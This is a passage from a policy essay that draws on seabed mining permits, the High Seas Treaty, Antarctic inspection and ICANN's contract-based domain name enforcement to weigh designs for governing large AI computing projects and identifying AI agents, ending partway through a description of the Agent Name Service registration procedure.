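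The United States never joined UNCLOS. Under its Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can license American citizens and companies to explore and mine the seabed in international waters. In April 2025 President Trump directed agencies by executive order to facilitate such mining, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) recounts. TMC USA applied the same month. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, had already warned that unilateral mining would violate international law.

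On 21 July 2025 the Council told the Secretary-General to require more information from contractors at risk of breaking their contracts. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority*, the Authority wrote to all 21 contractors, but the inquiry was clearly aimed at TMC's two subsidiaries. TMC told the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2025) that both were in full compliance, and it planned to keep their contracts while applying only through the United States. NORI called the Council's decision unlawful.

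In March 2026 the Commission picked out two contractors for "specific attention for possible non-compliance", and the Authority gave NORI until 31 May to answer its questions. On 19 March, the day the Council took note of this, NOAA received a new application from TMC USA for both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit. A January rule had made it possible to combine the two.

In April, NORI asked the Authority for the legal basis of its questions. The Commission's chair replied that the Commission was not in session. On 5 June, NORI and TOML filed suits against the Authority at the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the first contentious cases in the Chamber's history. They asked the Chamber to halt the inquiry until it had decided the dispute. NORI also wanted to stop the inquiry from affecting its request for a contract extension.

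Nauru sent its vice-president to speak at the hearing. According to ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the Authority had objected to Nauru taking part at this stage, but the Chamber held that a sponsoring state has a right to do so. The rule lets a sponsor explain how it supervises a contractor, but it also lets the contractor have a friendly government support it in court.

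The Chamber issued its orders on 18 July 2026. ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) explains the reasoning in NORI's case. UNCLOS forbids the Chamber to judge how the Authority uses its discretion, but the judges held that they could decide whether the Authority had followed due process. They found a real and imminent risk to NORI's right to a fair procedure. The Authority could continue the inquiry, but it had to explain the procedure and its questions well enough for NORI to answer meaningfully in a reasonable time. Both sides had to cooperate and avoid making the dispute worse. Hong (2026), in *Before Exploitation Begins*, reads the two orders as preserving the Authority's supervisory role while adding safeguards.

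Two days later, on 20 July, the Council considered NORI's extension. The contract dated from 22 July 2011 and would have expired that week. France, Germany and others said that approval would not prejudge the inquiry. Chile and Costa Rica wanted a contractor's record of compliance to count in such decisions. Greenpeace, an observer, complained that data NORI had collected under its contract had been used directly in TMC USA's application to the American regulator. The Council approved a five-year extension, in a decision identical to those for a German and a Chinese contractor. It also gave the Commission until the end of the Authority's 2027 session to clarify matters for the contractors under inquiry, when the inquiry will be about two years old.

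In August, NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) announced that TMC USA's combined application contained all the required information, but did not approve it. NOAA opened the application to public comment for 60 days and held a virtual hearing on 13 October. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that two conservation groups sued on 30 September over an exploration application that NOAA had certified, arguing that the agency had withheld relevant documents from the public. In the latest update, on 9 November, TMC said it expected NOAA to decide by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

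The case shows how much weaker a permission regime is when a major power stays outside it. The Authority can forbid NORI to mine without approval, but it has no power to make the United States refuse a permit. Its contracts are with the Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries, while the American applicant is a separate company. The draft mining rules may require parent companies to provide statements of liability, but in March 2026 the members had not agreed on this either. The American applications also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority had set aside for the Enterprise, its mining arm, which is supposed to work on behalf of all countries.

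Still, TMC applied to the Authority for the extension and went to court to protect its position, which suggests that an American permit alone is less useful than it appears. Duncan Currie, a lawyer who advises conservation groups, told RNZ that the company would find it very difficult to mine even with one. The mining ship belongs to Allseas, a contractor based in Switzerland, which is a party to UNCLOS. The convention bars parties from recognising rights to seabed minerals acquired outside it, so a supplier, insurer or smelter in a member state would take a legal risk by helping.

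The Council may have given up its best chance to use this leverage, because refusing to extend a contract would have been far easier than ending one. Ending a contract requires proof of serious and wilful violations and then a wait for the courts. Still, there were reasonable grounds for separating the extension from the inquiry, since the tests for an extension concern a contractor's work on its own plan and nobody had yet found a breach.

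### What the High Seas Treaty requires

The 2023 High Seas Treaty, formally the Agreement on Biodiversity Beyond National Jurisdiction (BBNJ), came into force on 17 January 2026. It allows its parties to create protected areas in the high seas and requires them to assess the effects of new activities there. It leaves seabed mining to the International Seabed Authority and most fishing questions to existing fisheries bodies.

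A party must screen any activity under its control that may have "more than a minor or transitory effect" on the sea, or whose effects are poorly understood. If the screening gives reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution or significant harm, the party must carry out a full assessment, which involves deciding what to study, consulting the public and other affected states, publishing a report and monitoring the activity afterwards.

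For example, if a French company wanted to operate 500 wave-powered data centres in the South Pacific, France would have to screen the project. If it decided that a full assessment was unnecessary, it would have to publish that decision and its reasons through the treaty's clearing house, an online platform where parties share information. Chile, or any other party, would then have 40 days to register its concerns, and the treaty's scientific body could make recommendations. France would have to consider them but would still decide whether the project went ahead. The United States has signed but not ratified the treaty, so Panthalassa's home government has no such duty.

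A committee will review how parties carry out the treaty. It must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", so it can question a party and make recommendations but cannot impose fines. A party that wants a binding ruling must use the treaty's separate procedures for disputes between states, which largely follow those of UNCLOS.

The treaty's voting rules are its main advance on older arrangements. The conference of the parties tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, it can decide most matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Creating a protected area requires three-quarters. A party then has 120 days to object, but only on certain grounds, and a party that objects must adopt alternative measures with an equivalent effect. One government therefore cannot block a decision, though it can sometimes limit how far the decision binds its own ships.

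Warships, military aircraft and naval support vessels are exempt from the treaty. Other government ships on non-commercial service are exempt from most of it, including impact assessment, although their governments should act consistently with the treaty as far as is reasonable. A commercial data centre vessel that rented some of its capacity to a navy would probably not be exempt, but it would be if the navy owned it and ran it as a support ship.

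Much of this has been agreed but is not yet in place. The first conference, in January 2027, has to adopt rules of procedure, set up the scientific body and the compliance committee, arrange the finances and decide how the clearing house will work. It must also choose where to base the secretariat, which Belgium, Chile and China have offered to host.

### Antarctica: open bases and a veto for everyone

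Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 left these claims unresolved. Under article IV, neither joining the treaty nor anything a state does while it is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one. A British scientist can therefore work beside an Argentine base without either government conceding anything. The arrangement held even in 1982, when the two countries went to war over the Falkland Islands.

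The parties to the Antarctic Treaty could agree on inspection because they did not have to settle whose territory Antarctica was. Article VII gives observers "complete freedom of access at any time" to every area of Antarctica, including all stations and equipment, and to ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading there. Observers need neither the host's consent nor advance notice, although many teams give notice as a courtesy. They remain under their own country's jurisdiction throughout, so the host cannot arrest them for what they find. Only the treaty's 29 consultative parties, the states with a vote, can appoint observers. Another 29 states belong to the treaty without a vote.

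Inspections are rare, mainly because they are expensive. The consultative parties have carried out more than 50 inspection missions since 1963, roughly one a year, on a continent with around 70 research stations. A single mission may visit several sites, as in February 2020, when an American team inspected an Italian station, a South Korean one and one that China was building. Inspectors can recommend changes but cannot close a station or fine its operator, so the main pressure on a government is that every other party will read their report.

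Decisions require the agreement of all the consultative parties. In 2022 China blocked a proposal, supported by most of the others, to give emperor penguins special protection. A related body that manages fishing in the Southern Ocean also requires all its members to agree. In 2024 they could not agree to renew a rule that spread the krill catch over several areas, so the rule lapsed. The following season the fleet concentrated its fishing and reached the overall limit of 620,000 tonnes so early that the fishery closed in August 2025.

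A veto does more damage when a rule has an expiry date. Renewing the krill rule required every state's agreement, so a single state that disliked it could block renewal and let it lapse. Permanent rules are much safer under consensus. The ban on Antarctic mining, agreed in 1991, has no expiry date, so a state that wants to end it has to persuade the rest.

### Permits for large computing projects

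Only the Authority can give a seabed contractor an exclusive tract that most governments will respect. An AI company planning a data centre in Texas can buy land, electricity and chips under national law, and it would gain nothing from internationally recognised exclusive rights to the site. An international permit would matter to the company only if governments required it for access to something the company could not easily replace, such as advanced chips.

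Orbital data centres are a better candidate. They have few operators so far, their launches are impossible to hide, and they depend on radio frequencies that governments already coordinate. They also have years of preparation ahead of them, so a 40-day period for foreign governments to comment would be a small burden on their operators.

The High Seas Treaty offers a workable procedure for reviewing large computing projects. The state of registry would publish an assessment, other governments could comment, and the state of registry would then decide whether to approve the project. An assessment under the treaty centres on harm to the marine environment, so it would cover heat, noise and collisions with whales but not fraud. An assessment of computing would have to cover who can shut an AI agent down, what customer records the operator keeps, and how a foreign prosecutor can obtain them.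 It might not stop a bad project, but it would put this information on record before anyone needed it.

Giving an international council the final say would provide stronger control but be much harder to achieve. The International Seabed Authority has spent twelve years on rules for commercial seabed mining, which has not yet begun, and 49 of its members are at least two years behind on their contributions. Seabed mining can wait because the mineral nodules will still be there when the rules are ready. If rules for AI permits took as long, companies would have replaced the models they were written for several times before the rules were finished.

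Land-based projects also raise a measurement problem. A permit rule would probably apply above a certain amount of computing power, but more efficient training methods would let later projects achieve the same results below that threshold. A company could also stay below it by dividing the work among several sites. The rule would need regular, binding updates, and the krill case is a reason not to require unanimity for them.

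### State sponsors for AI developers

Sponsorship is more promising than a global permit because it builds on powers that states already have. If Canada sponsored the developer and Brazil the operator in the case of the missing machine parts, the 2011 opinion indicates that each state would need a law on AI agents, officials to check compliance, and the power to order a company to fix or withdraw its system. The standard would rise as experts learned more about how agents fail, without a new treaty each time.

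The duty to provide a remedy would help the Japanese buyer most, because Brazil would have promised in advance that its courts would hear the claim. But the gap in liability would remain. If Brazil had supervised the firm properly and the firm was bankrupt, the buyer would recover nothing from either.

Two lessons from NORI would improve the design. A company should need sponsorship from the country where its managers actually control it, so that a Canadian or American developer could not satisfy the rule with a subsidiary in a small island state. The agreement should also bind the parent company and its other subsidiaries. If the Authority had obtained such a promise from TMC, it could have treated the American application itself as a breach, without having to ask what NORI had done to help.

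Someone would also need to watch the sponsors, since Nauru appeared in court on its contractor's side. A government that depends on one company for fees or jobs has the same reason to be lenient as an open ship registry does. The Council has urged sponsoring states to report on non-compliance by their contractors, but a second body would have to check those reports. Sponsorship would constrain companies only if suppliers, such as chip sellers, refused to deal with those that lack a sponsor.

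### Inspectors in data centres

Antarctic inspection works partly because the bases hold few secrets. The Antarctic Treaty bans military measures and requires scientists to share their results. AI data centres, however, contain trade secrets, customers' private records and sometimes military work, and a visitor could carry out a copy of a model's weights on a few drives. Antarctic inspection is also reciprocal, since many of the states that send inspectors have stations of their own. Only a few states have very large AI data centres, so most states would inspect without being inspected, and the states with the data centres would gain little by agreeing.

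Inspecting often enough would also be difficult. Even an occasional visit will reveal an Antarctic station, which takes years to build, but an AI training run can start and finish between visits. For example, a site with 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second and doing useful work 40% of the time, would perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. It would complete a very large training run of 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, so an inspector who came once a year could miss twelve such runs.

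Visits could still establish some facts that are hard to fake. Inspectors could count the chips, compare the number with sales records and check the electricity supply, then calculate the most computing the site could have done since the last visit. To learn what the chips had been doing, they would need logs that the operator could not alter, and software that could check those logs without exposing customers' data. Governments would also have to decide whether inspectors should come from rival states, as in Antarctica, or from an international staff. American and Chinese companies would probably find an international staff easier to accept, though neither country's government has shown much interest in either arrangement.

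The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims may be easier to adapt for AI than its inspections. States disagree about who may regulate an AI agent running on a satellite, and a government may refuse to cooperate with a foreign inquiry for fear of conceding that the other state has jurisdiction. A clause modelled on article IV of the treaty could provide that answering a request for logs or allowing a visit does not affect any state's claim to jurisdiction. Governments could then exchange evidence about a fraud while still disagreeing about whose law applied to it.

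### When the object is code and the activity has begun

All three regimes govern activity in a particular place. A ship that collects nodules has to stay above them for months, and an Antarctic station can't be moved quickly. An operator can move an AI agent to another country within minutes of an inspector's arrival. Inspection is therefore suited to the buildings and chips that large projects need, and permission to the stage before training. Neither is much use against an agent that runs on a few rented servers.

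The seabed and Antarctic rules also came before commercial mining began. Members of the Authority can therefore debate a pause, which 46 countries now support, without having to close any mines, and the Antarctic parties had none to close when they banned mining. AI systems, by contrast, already have users in almost every country, and the Authority's procedures, designed for 21 contractors, could not handle every business that runs an agent. A new permit requirement would have to exempt existing AI systems, as the EU did for many high-risk ones, or put ordinary users in breach on its first day. An exemption would favour the companies that had released their systems first.

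The main choice left in designing a permit system is which future steps should require a permit. Publishing a model's weights is an obvious candidate, because withdrawing the permit afterwards would not bring back the copies. If the Authority approved a contractor's plan too hastily, it could at least order the contractor to stop collecting nodules.

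## Enforcement by contract: how internet naming works

Internet names have had worldwide rules since the late 1990s without a treaty, whereas common rules for the seabed and the high seas required treaties. A Brazilian firm that wants a name ending in .com has to accept conditions that come from the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California. If the firm breaks them, it can lose the name without the approval of a Brazilian court.

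### How a lookup works

Computers on the internet find one another by numerical addresses, and the domain name system (DNS) translates names into those numbers. Suppose the Brazilian firm's agent takes orders at shop.example.com, and the Japanese buyer of the missing machine parts types in that name. The lookup runs from right to left:

1. The buyer's device sends the name to a resolver, a computer that an internet provider or a company such as Google runs for this purpose.
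2. The resolver queries a root server, which holds the root zone, a list of every ending and the servers responsible for it. The reply gives the addresses of the .com servers.
3. The resolver queries a .com server and learns which servers the holder of example.com has chosen.
4. One of those servers supplies the shop's numerical address, and the buyer's device connects to it.

Resolvers store each answer for hours or days, so most lookups never reach the root. The root zone is a small file listing roughly 1,400 endings. Twelve organisations, including NASA and the American company Verisign, run root servers around the world that hold identical copies of it, and ICANN decides which endings it contains.

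No treaty obliges anyone to use this file. Resolver operators use it because a name is most useful when it leads to the same place everywhere. Several groups have set up rival roots, but few resolvers use them, so most people cannot reach a name that exists only in a rival root. A company that wants to run a generic ending, such as .com or .shop, therefore needs ICANN to list it, which ICANN will do only if the company signs a contract.

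### The chain of contracts

A company called a registry runs each domain ending, and companies called registrars sell names under it. Verisign is the registry for .com, and GoDaddy is one of about 3,000 registrars.

| Contract | Parties | What the first party can do if the second breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Registry agreement | ICANN and the registry | End the agreement and give the ending to another company |
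| Accreditation agreement | ICANN and the registrar | Stop the registrar from selling names and move its existing ones elsewhere |
| Registry–registrar agreement | The registry and the registrar | Cut the registrar off from that ending |
| Registration agreement | The registrar and the holder of a name | Suspend, cancel or transfer the name |

ICANN has no contract with the holder of a name, so to stop a single name it has to press the registrar or the registry to act. Either can put a hold on the name, which makes lookups fail. The hold doesn't affect the server behind the name, so the Brazilian firm's agent would keep running and could write to the buyer from another address.

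ICANN enforces its contracts mostly in private. Its *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) counts 3,919 enforcement actions under all its contracts in the 20 months to December 2025, but only 22 public notices of breach. A registrar can lose its accreditation if it does not fix a breach in time, and the breach is often a failure to pay fees. In April 2026, ICANN sent termination notices to eleven registrars, mainly for overdue payments, according to its *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026).

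### Disputes over names

The oldest test of the chain is the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, which ICANN approved in October 1999 to deal with people who registered other companies' trademarks as names. A trademark owner might otherwise have faced the same obstacles abroad as the Japanese buyer. ICANN's *Uniform domain name dispute resolution policy* (1999) avoids all this by forming part of the holder's own registration agreement. The complainant has to prove three things:

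1. The name is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the complainant has rights.
2. The holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the name.
3. The holder registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

The complainant files with a dispute-resolution provider approved by ICANN, asks for one panellist or three, and pays the fee. The busiest provider, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, has long charged $1,500 for one panellist to decide a case covering up to five names, and $4,000 for three panellists. The holder then has 20 days to respond and can insist on three panellists by contributing to the cost, according to *Domain Dispute Resolution* by the registrar 10Corp. The panel decides from written evidence, without a hearing, and has up to 14 days to do so, according to NIPC Branding's *Domain Name Disputes*,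 whose author is on WIPO's list of panellists. A case usually takes about two months in total.

A panel can transfer the name to the complainant or cancel it, but cannot award money. The registrar waits ten business days before carrying out the decision. If the holder goes to court in that time, the registrar leaves the name unchanged until the case ends. Otherwise, its contract with ICANN requires it to comply.

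WIPO handled a record 6,282 domain name disputes in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). WIPO and the American provider Forum together issued 8,236 decisions, eight fewer than the year before. WIPO has resolved more than 80,000 cases in 25 years, a volume of cross-border disputes that few international courts could handle.

Complainants have won roughly 95% of decided cases in recent years, partly because many domain holders never reply. Complainants also choose the dispute-resolution provider, which gives providers a commercial reason to please them. Outright misuse seems rare, though. Isenberg (2025), in *Domain Dispute Digest*, reports that panels found the complaint abusive in 1.3% of decisions in the second quarter of 2025.

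The policy works because it is limited to a narrow question about something the registrar can transfer. If the Brazilian firm had sold its parts under a domain name that imitated a Japanese manufacturer's trademark, the manufacturer could probably have taken the name within two months. The buyer could not have used the procedure, because the buyer owns no trademark and wants a deposit back.

### The duty to act on abuse

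Until 2024, registrars' contracts required them to investigate reports of abuse but did not clearly require them to stop it. ICANN published amendments in May 2023, and registries and registrars voted on them that autumn. *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing from ICANN's GAC, the committee through which governments advise ICANN, records that 80% of registries and 94% of registrars approved them. The new terms took effect on 5 April 2024 and also bound the companies that had not voted for them. The process took under a year, while the seabed mining rules are still unfinished.

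A registrar with actionable evidence that someone is using one of its domain names for DNS abuse must now act promptly to stop or disrupt it, and registries have a similar duty. The contractual definition of DNS abuse, given in ICANN's *Contractual Compliance gTLD Registry Audit Report* (2026), covers malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (diverting people from a real site to a fake one), and spam that delivers any of these.

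ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations under these terms in their first two years and resolved more than 480, according to *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a summary of the official figures by the registrar NiceNIC. About two-thirds led a registrar or registry to stop the abuse. The investigations dealt directly with more than 25,000 domain names.

ICANN can also make a company change how it works, which matters more than action against individual names. The domain ending .top had been notorious for years, but ICANN could do little until the registry's contract required it to mitigate abuse. In July 2024 ICANN sent the registry the first breach notice under the amendments. The registry then introduced systems that caught over 450,000 malicious names within a few months.

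Registrars can now lose their accreditation over abuse too. Trustname, an Estonian company that advertised itself as "bulletproof", received four breach notices in 78 days during the summer of 2026. For weeks, it had left up names that impersonated banks and a government tax agency. CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* reports that the median share of Trustname's names reported for phishing rose from about 0.7% in January to about 10% in August, while the company was supposedly fixing the problem. ICANN terminated Trustname's accreditation on 27 August, the first time it had done so to a registrar for DNS abuse.

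The termination penalized Trustname more than its customers. NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) explains that another registrar takes over all of a terminated company's generic domain names, and the holders keep them at no extra cost. A phishing site stays online after the transfer unless the new registrar suspends it.

### What outside measurements show

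The DNS Research Federation measured how quickly registries and registrars disabled names that security services had reported for phishing or malware. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the share they disabled within 24 hours rose from 13% to 20%, and the share within seven days rose from 20% to about 55%. This is progress, but many attacks are over within a day, so most victims had probably handed over their passwords by the time the names were disabled. The measurements also began five months after the amendments took effect, so there is no earlier figure for judging how much of the improvement the contracts caused.

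Other figures are much higher. *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*, by SIDN, the registry for the Dutch ending .nl, reports that the share of abuse reports leading to successful intervention rose from 84% to 94% by the end of 2024. NetBeacon found monthly averages of 80% to 90%. The DNS Research Federation attributes the gap between its figures and NetBeacon's mainly to method. NetBeacon allows 30 days for a response, counts a name once in that period, and seems to include action by hosting companies. The 24-hour rate is more useful to a person about to click on a link.

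None of these rates measures how many bad names people register. Rose and Aaron (2026), in *Submission of Interisle research report*, found that 8.5 million of the 85 million generic names created in 2025 were on security companies' blocklists by May 2026. Allowing for names that the lists miss or have yet to catch, they estimate that malicious buyers may have registered 16.8 million, or 20%. Even after .top's reforms, 35% of its new names were blocklisted. CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse* objects that blocklists measure reputation, which is broader than the abuse that the contracts cover. The objection is fair, so the 20% is a poor measure of how many names registrars had a duty to suspend. Registrars also suspend many names without prompting from ICANN. Still, the millions of suspect names registered each year far exceed the 25,000 that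 ICANN's investigations dealt with in two years.

### Registering another name

Much of that gap exists because new names are easy to get. FUNNULL, a company that supplies infrastructure to online investment scams, registered long runs of numbered names, many of them between 00001.loan and 99999.loan, and similar names under other endings and through other registrars. The United States sanctioned it in May 2025. Rose and Aaron found that it went on to register thousands more .loan names, including large sets at American registrars, though the law barred those registrars from dealing with it.

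The registrars and the registry removed about 7% of the blocklisted .loan names within a year of registration. Rose and Aaron also traced nearly 32,000 other names that fitted the same pattern but were on no blocklist, and found that none had been removed. Low prices make the problem worse. One registrar was selling .bond names for about 75 cents each, and research that Rose and Aaron cite links each dollar cut from a name's price to a 49% increase in malicious registrations.

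An obvious remedy is to require a registrar that finds one abusive domain name to check the customer's other names. An ICANN working group began drafting such a rule in 2026 and aims to publish an initial report by February 2027. The rule would work better against a customer who uses one account than against one who spreads purchases over several registrars, as FUNNULL did.

### Endings and conduct outside the contracts

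Generic endings account for 63% of all names, by Rose and Aaron's count. Nearly all the rest are country-code endings such as .br and .ru, which bodies in each country run under local rules. Some of these bodies have exchanged letters or signed light agreements with ICANN, and others have no agreement at all. None has to adopt the dispute policy or the abuse amendments, so a country's registry that chose to shelter fraudsters would not be breaking any promise to ICANN. CircleID's *DNIB Reports 392.5 Million Domain Name Registrations in Q1 2026* gives the worldwide total, which means about 145 million names are outside these rules. Abuse is still more common among generic endings, which account for about 82% of blocklisted names.

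ICANN could still delete the whole ending from the root, and Ukraine asked it to do so in 2022. Fedorov (2022), then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, wrote to ICANN on 28 February, four days after Russia invaded, to request "strict sanctions" in the naming system. He asked it to revoke .ru, .рф and .su, help revoke the security certificates of sites that used them, and shut down the root servers in Russia.

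ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused Ukraine's request in early March. Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off from the domain space* quotes his statement that the organisation has "no sanction-levying authority". Marby also wrote, according to TechRadar's *ICANN rejects call to remove Russian domains from the Internet*, that no one actor can control the internet or shut it down. This was true of the internet as a whole, but it somewhat understated the power that control of the root gives. Removing the three entries would have caused resolvers outside Russia to lose the names under them within about two days, as their stored answers expired. Readers abroad would have lost access to independent Russian newspapers as well as government sites.

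Some people who wanted Russia punished supported ICANN's refusal. The Internet Governance Project's *ICANN, Ukraine and leveraging Internet identifiers* (2022) backed economic sanctions but called Ukraine's request dangerous, because global communication depends on neutral administration of names and numbers. Governments tolerate a single root under a Californian organisation largely because it does not use the root against them. Removing Russia would also have given China and others good reason to build their own roots, and ICANN would have lost the universal use on which its power depends.

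ICANN's bylaws also forbid it to regulate the content that internet services carry, except within its narrow mission. Phishing counts as abuse of the naming system, but a false promise to deliver machine parts, made on a website under the seller's real name, is ordinary fraud. Registrars have an older duty to investigate reports of illegal activity, and ICANN has issued one breach notice over nearly 20,000 domain names allegedly linked to investment and cryptocurrency fraud. But neither ICANN nor a registrar will decide whether the Brazilian firm's agent lied to its customer.

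Even phishing can happen below the level the contracts reach. CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not* describes an analysis of 29,300 phishing indicators, nearly a third of which were associated with hosting platforms. Many such platforms give each customer an address under the platform's domain name. A registrar that suspended that name to stop one criminal would also take down every other customer's site.

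### Where the chain is strong and where it is weak

ICANN controls access to the root, and registries and registrars for generic endings cannot do business without that access. ICANN has less power over the people and companies that register names. A well-known retailer would lose a great deal with its .com name, but a fraudster might lose only the 75 cents paid for a name. An AI agent's operator may not need a name at all, because an agent that negotiates through a messaging app or buys parts by connecting to suppliers' software relies on names that belong to other companies.

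Parties further down the chain of contracts also have less say over the terms. Registries and registrars negotiated the 2024 amendments and voted on them. Governments commented on the text, but ICANN put it to the vote unchanged. Domain holders accept standard terms they cannot negotiate. People who lose money to phishing have the least say, although they have the most at stake. They can complain to a registrar or to ICANN, but the contracts give them no right to sue a registrar for breach. ICANN answers to a wider community through its own review procedures, and until 2016 the US government oversaw its management of the root.

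### AI contracts that resemble the chain

Access to a model over the internet is the closest equivalent in AI. An operator that rents a model this way sends a request to the developer's computers each time its agent needs to decide something, so the developer can stop the agent by closing the account. In one respect this is stronger than control over a name, because a server keeps running after a registrar suspends its name, while an agent cannot plan its next step without a model. The developer may also be able to read the requests and learn what the agent was promising customers. Developers also sell access through cloud companies and app builders, and require them to pass usage rules on to their own customers, much as registrars pass ICANN's terms on to name holders.

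Cloud providers also enforce rules by contract. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry after press reports that the Israeli military was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The company acted without a court order, relying on its own terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The military reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon.

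The licence for a downloadable model is much weaker than ICANN's contracts. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who shares the model to include the licence terms. But if a user breaks the terms, their copy keeps working, and Meta would have to sue in a court with power over that user, which ICANN's contracts were meant to make unnecessary.

AI has no equivalent of the naming system's root. If the Canadian developer cut off the Brazilian firm, the firm could connect the same agent to another company's model, sometimes by changing a few lines of code, or run a published model itself. The holder of a suspended .com name can also find another registrar, but that registrar has signed the same contract with ICANN, so the same rules apply. The Brazilian firm's next supplier may have different rules or none.

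Advanced chips come closest to a root, but a chip's buyer needs the manufacturer only once, while a name's holder has to renew the name and depends on the root for as long as the name is in use. Governments could create something closer to a root by requiring all cloud companies and developers to put the same duties in their contracts. Shops and banks might create a similar effect by demanding a credential from every agent. Whoever controlled such a system would soon face requests like Ukraine's, and refusing them would be harder to defend because AI suppliers already make judgements about what their customers do.

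Some parts of the naming system would be useful even without a root. The largest developers could adopt a common definition of agent abuse, promise to act promptly on reports backed by good evidence, and publish notices about resellers that ignore such reports. They would need to be careful about competition law, since rivals that agree to refuse the same customers may be running an illegal boycott. They could also let an independent panel hear complaints that an agent was impersonating a company. The panel could order the agent's suspension, which would take effect after a short delay so that the operator could go to court. At present, an operator that loses its account can usually appeal only to the company that closed it.

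## Names and identifiers for AI agents

An agent identifier is a name or credential that lets others recognise an AI agent and find out who is responsible for it. Shops and banks can require one from every agent only if a suitable one exists. In 2026, domain-name companies proposed several, and Chinese state bodies finished building one.

### From an act to someone who answers for it

The Japanese buyer of the missing machine parts has a message that promises delivery. To enforce that promise, the buyer must show that a particular agent sent the message and that a particular person or company answers for the agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) treats accountability as these two links, which a court joins. A digital signature can connect the message to the agent. The agent signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching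 public key. Connecting the agent to its owner requires a record kept by someone trustworthy.

He and his colleagues argue that nothing else gives a victim a legal remedy. A platform can log everything an anonymous agent does and still have nobody to sue. A bad reputation warns future customers but does not compensate those already harmed, and controls meant to prevent harm sometimes fail.

A record of an agent's owner matters more when the harm crosses a border. Without one, a prosecutor in Tokyo does not know which foreign government to ask for help. But the record cannot replace that government's help, and the buyer would still have to go to a Brazilian court.

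### Four schemes built on domain names

Domain names are an obvious starting point because every connected computer can look them up and every name has a registrant who accepted a contract. Eleven agent-identity proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, rely on the domain name system to some degree, according to a chart from a June workshop of the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2026). Large companies back three of the eleven, as well as a proposal from Verisign that is not on the chart.

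The network company Infoblox first developed DNS-AID, which helps agents find one another. *DNS-AID* (Mozley, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses existing types of domain record, so an organisation can publish its agents' addresses under its own domain name without joining a central directory. Another party learns where to connect, but little about who is responsible for the agents beyond the domain name.

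Verisign proposes two new types of DNS record in *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026). The first holds an agent's address, communication protocol, capabilities and certificate details together, so that a failed lookup cannot leave a client with only some of them. In the paper's example, a hotel-booking agent has the name booking._agents.example.com. The second type lists the agents that a domain's owner wants to advertise. The owner writes the description of what each agent can do, and nobody checks it.

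DNSid deals most directly with accountability. Identity Digital (2026), which runs hundreds of domain endings, launched it in April. *DNS-Anchored Durable Identity for AI Agents (DNSid)* (Ihsanullah, 2026) describes a design in which each agent's record names a domain, and the registrant of that domain answers for the agent. The registrant and the agent must both sign the first entry in a permanent log, so neither can falsely claim a link to the other. If an agent signs a financial report and then shuts down, an auditor can still find out months later who was responsible for the agent. The chain of responsibility must end at a person or organisation, not another agent.

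However, the registrant's real name can stay hidden. Finding it may require help from the registrar or registry, or a court order, and even these steps will not identify a registrant who gave a false name. DNSid also leaves revocation to the registrant, who runs the service that reports whether an agent's identity is still valid. A dishonest operator's agent would therefore be reported as revoked only if the operator chose to report it.

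### An agent's name from registration to revocation

The Agent Name Service (ANS) has the most detailed procedure. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, motivate it with a company whose payment agent has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent and cannot tell whether that agent is genuine. Their worked example is a customer-support agent, version 1.5.0, at support.example.com:

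1. The operator sends a registration authority the domain name, the version number, at least one address where the agent takes requests, and a request for an identity certificate. It may add a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for a registered organisation.
2. The authority gives the operator a test value to publish under the domain, which proves that the operator controls it.
3. The operator receives a certificate for version 1.5.0 and, unless it already has one, an ordinary website certificate for the domain.
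4. The authority enters the registration in a public log, and the operator adds records to the domain that point to the agent and to its log entry.
5. A customer's agent looks up those records, picks the newest version that uses a protocol it understands, and connects.
6. The customer's agent chooses how much to check. At the bronze level it checks the website certificate. Silver adds a comparison with a fingerprint of the certificate in the domain's records, and gold adds proof from the log.
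7. To retire the agent, the operator asks for revocation. The authority cancels the certificates, logs the event and lists the domain records to delete.

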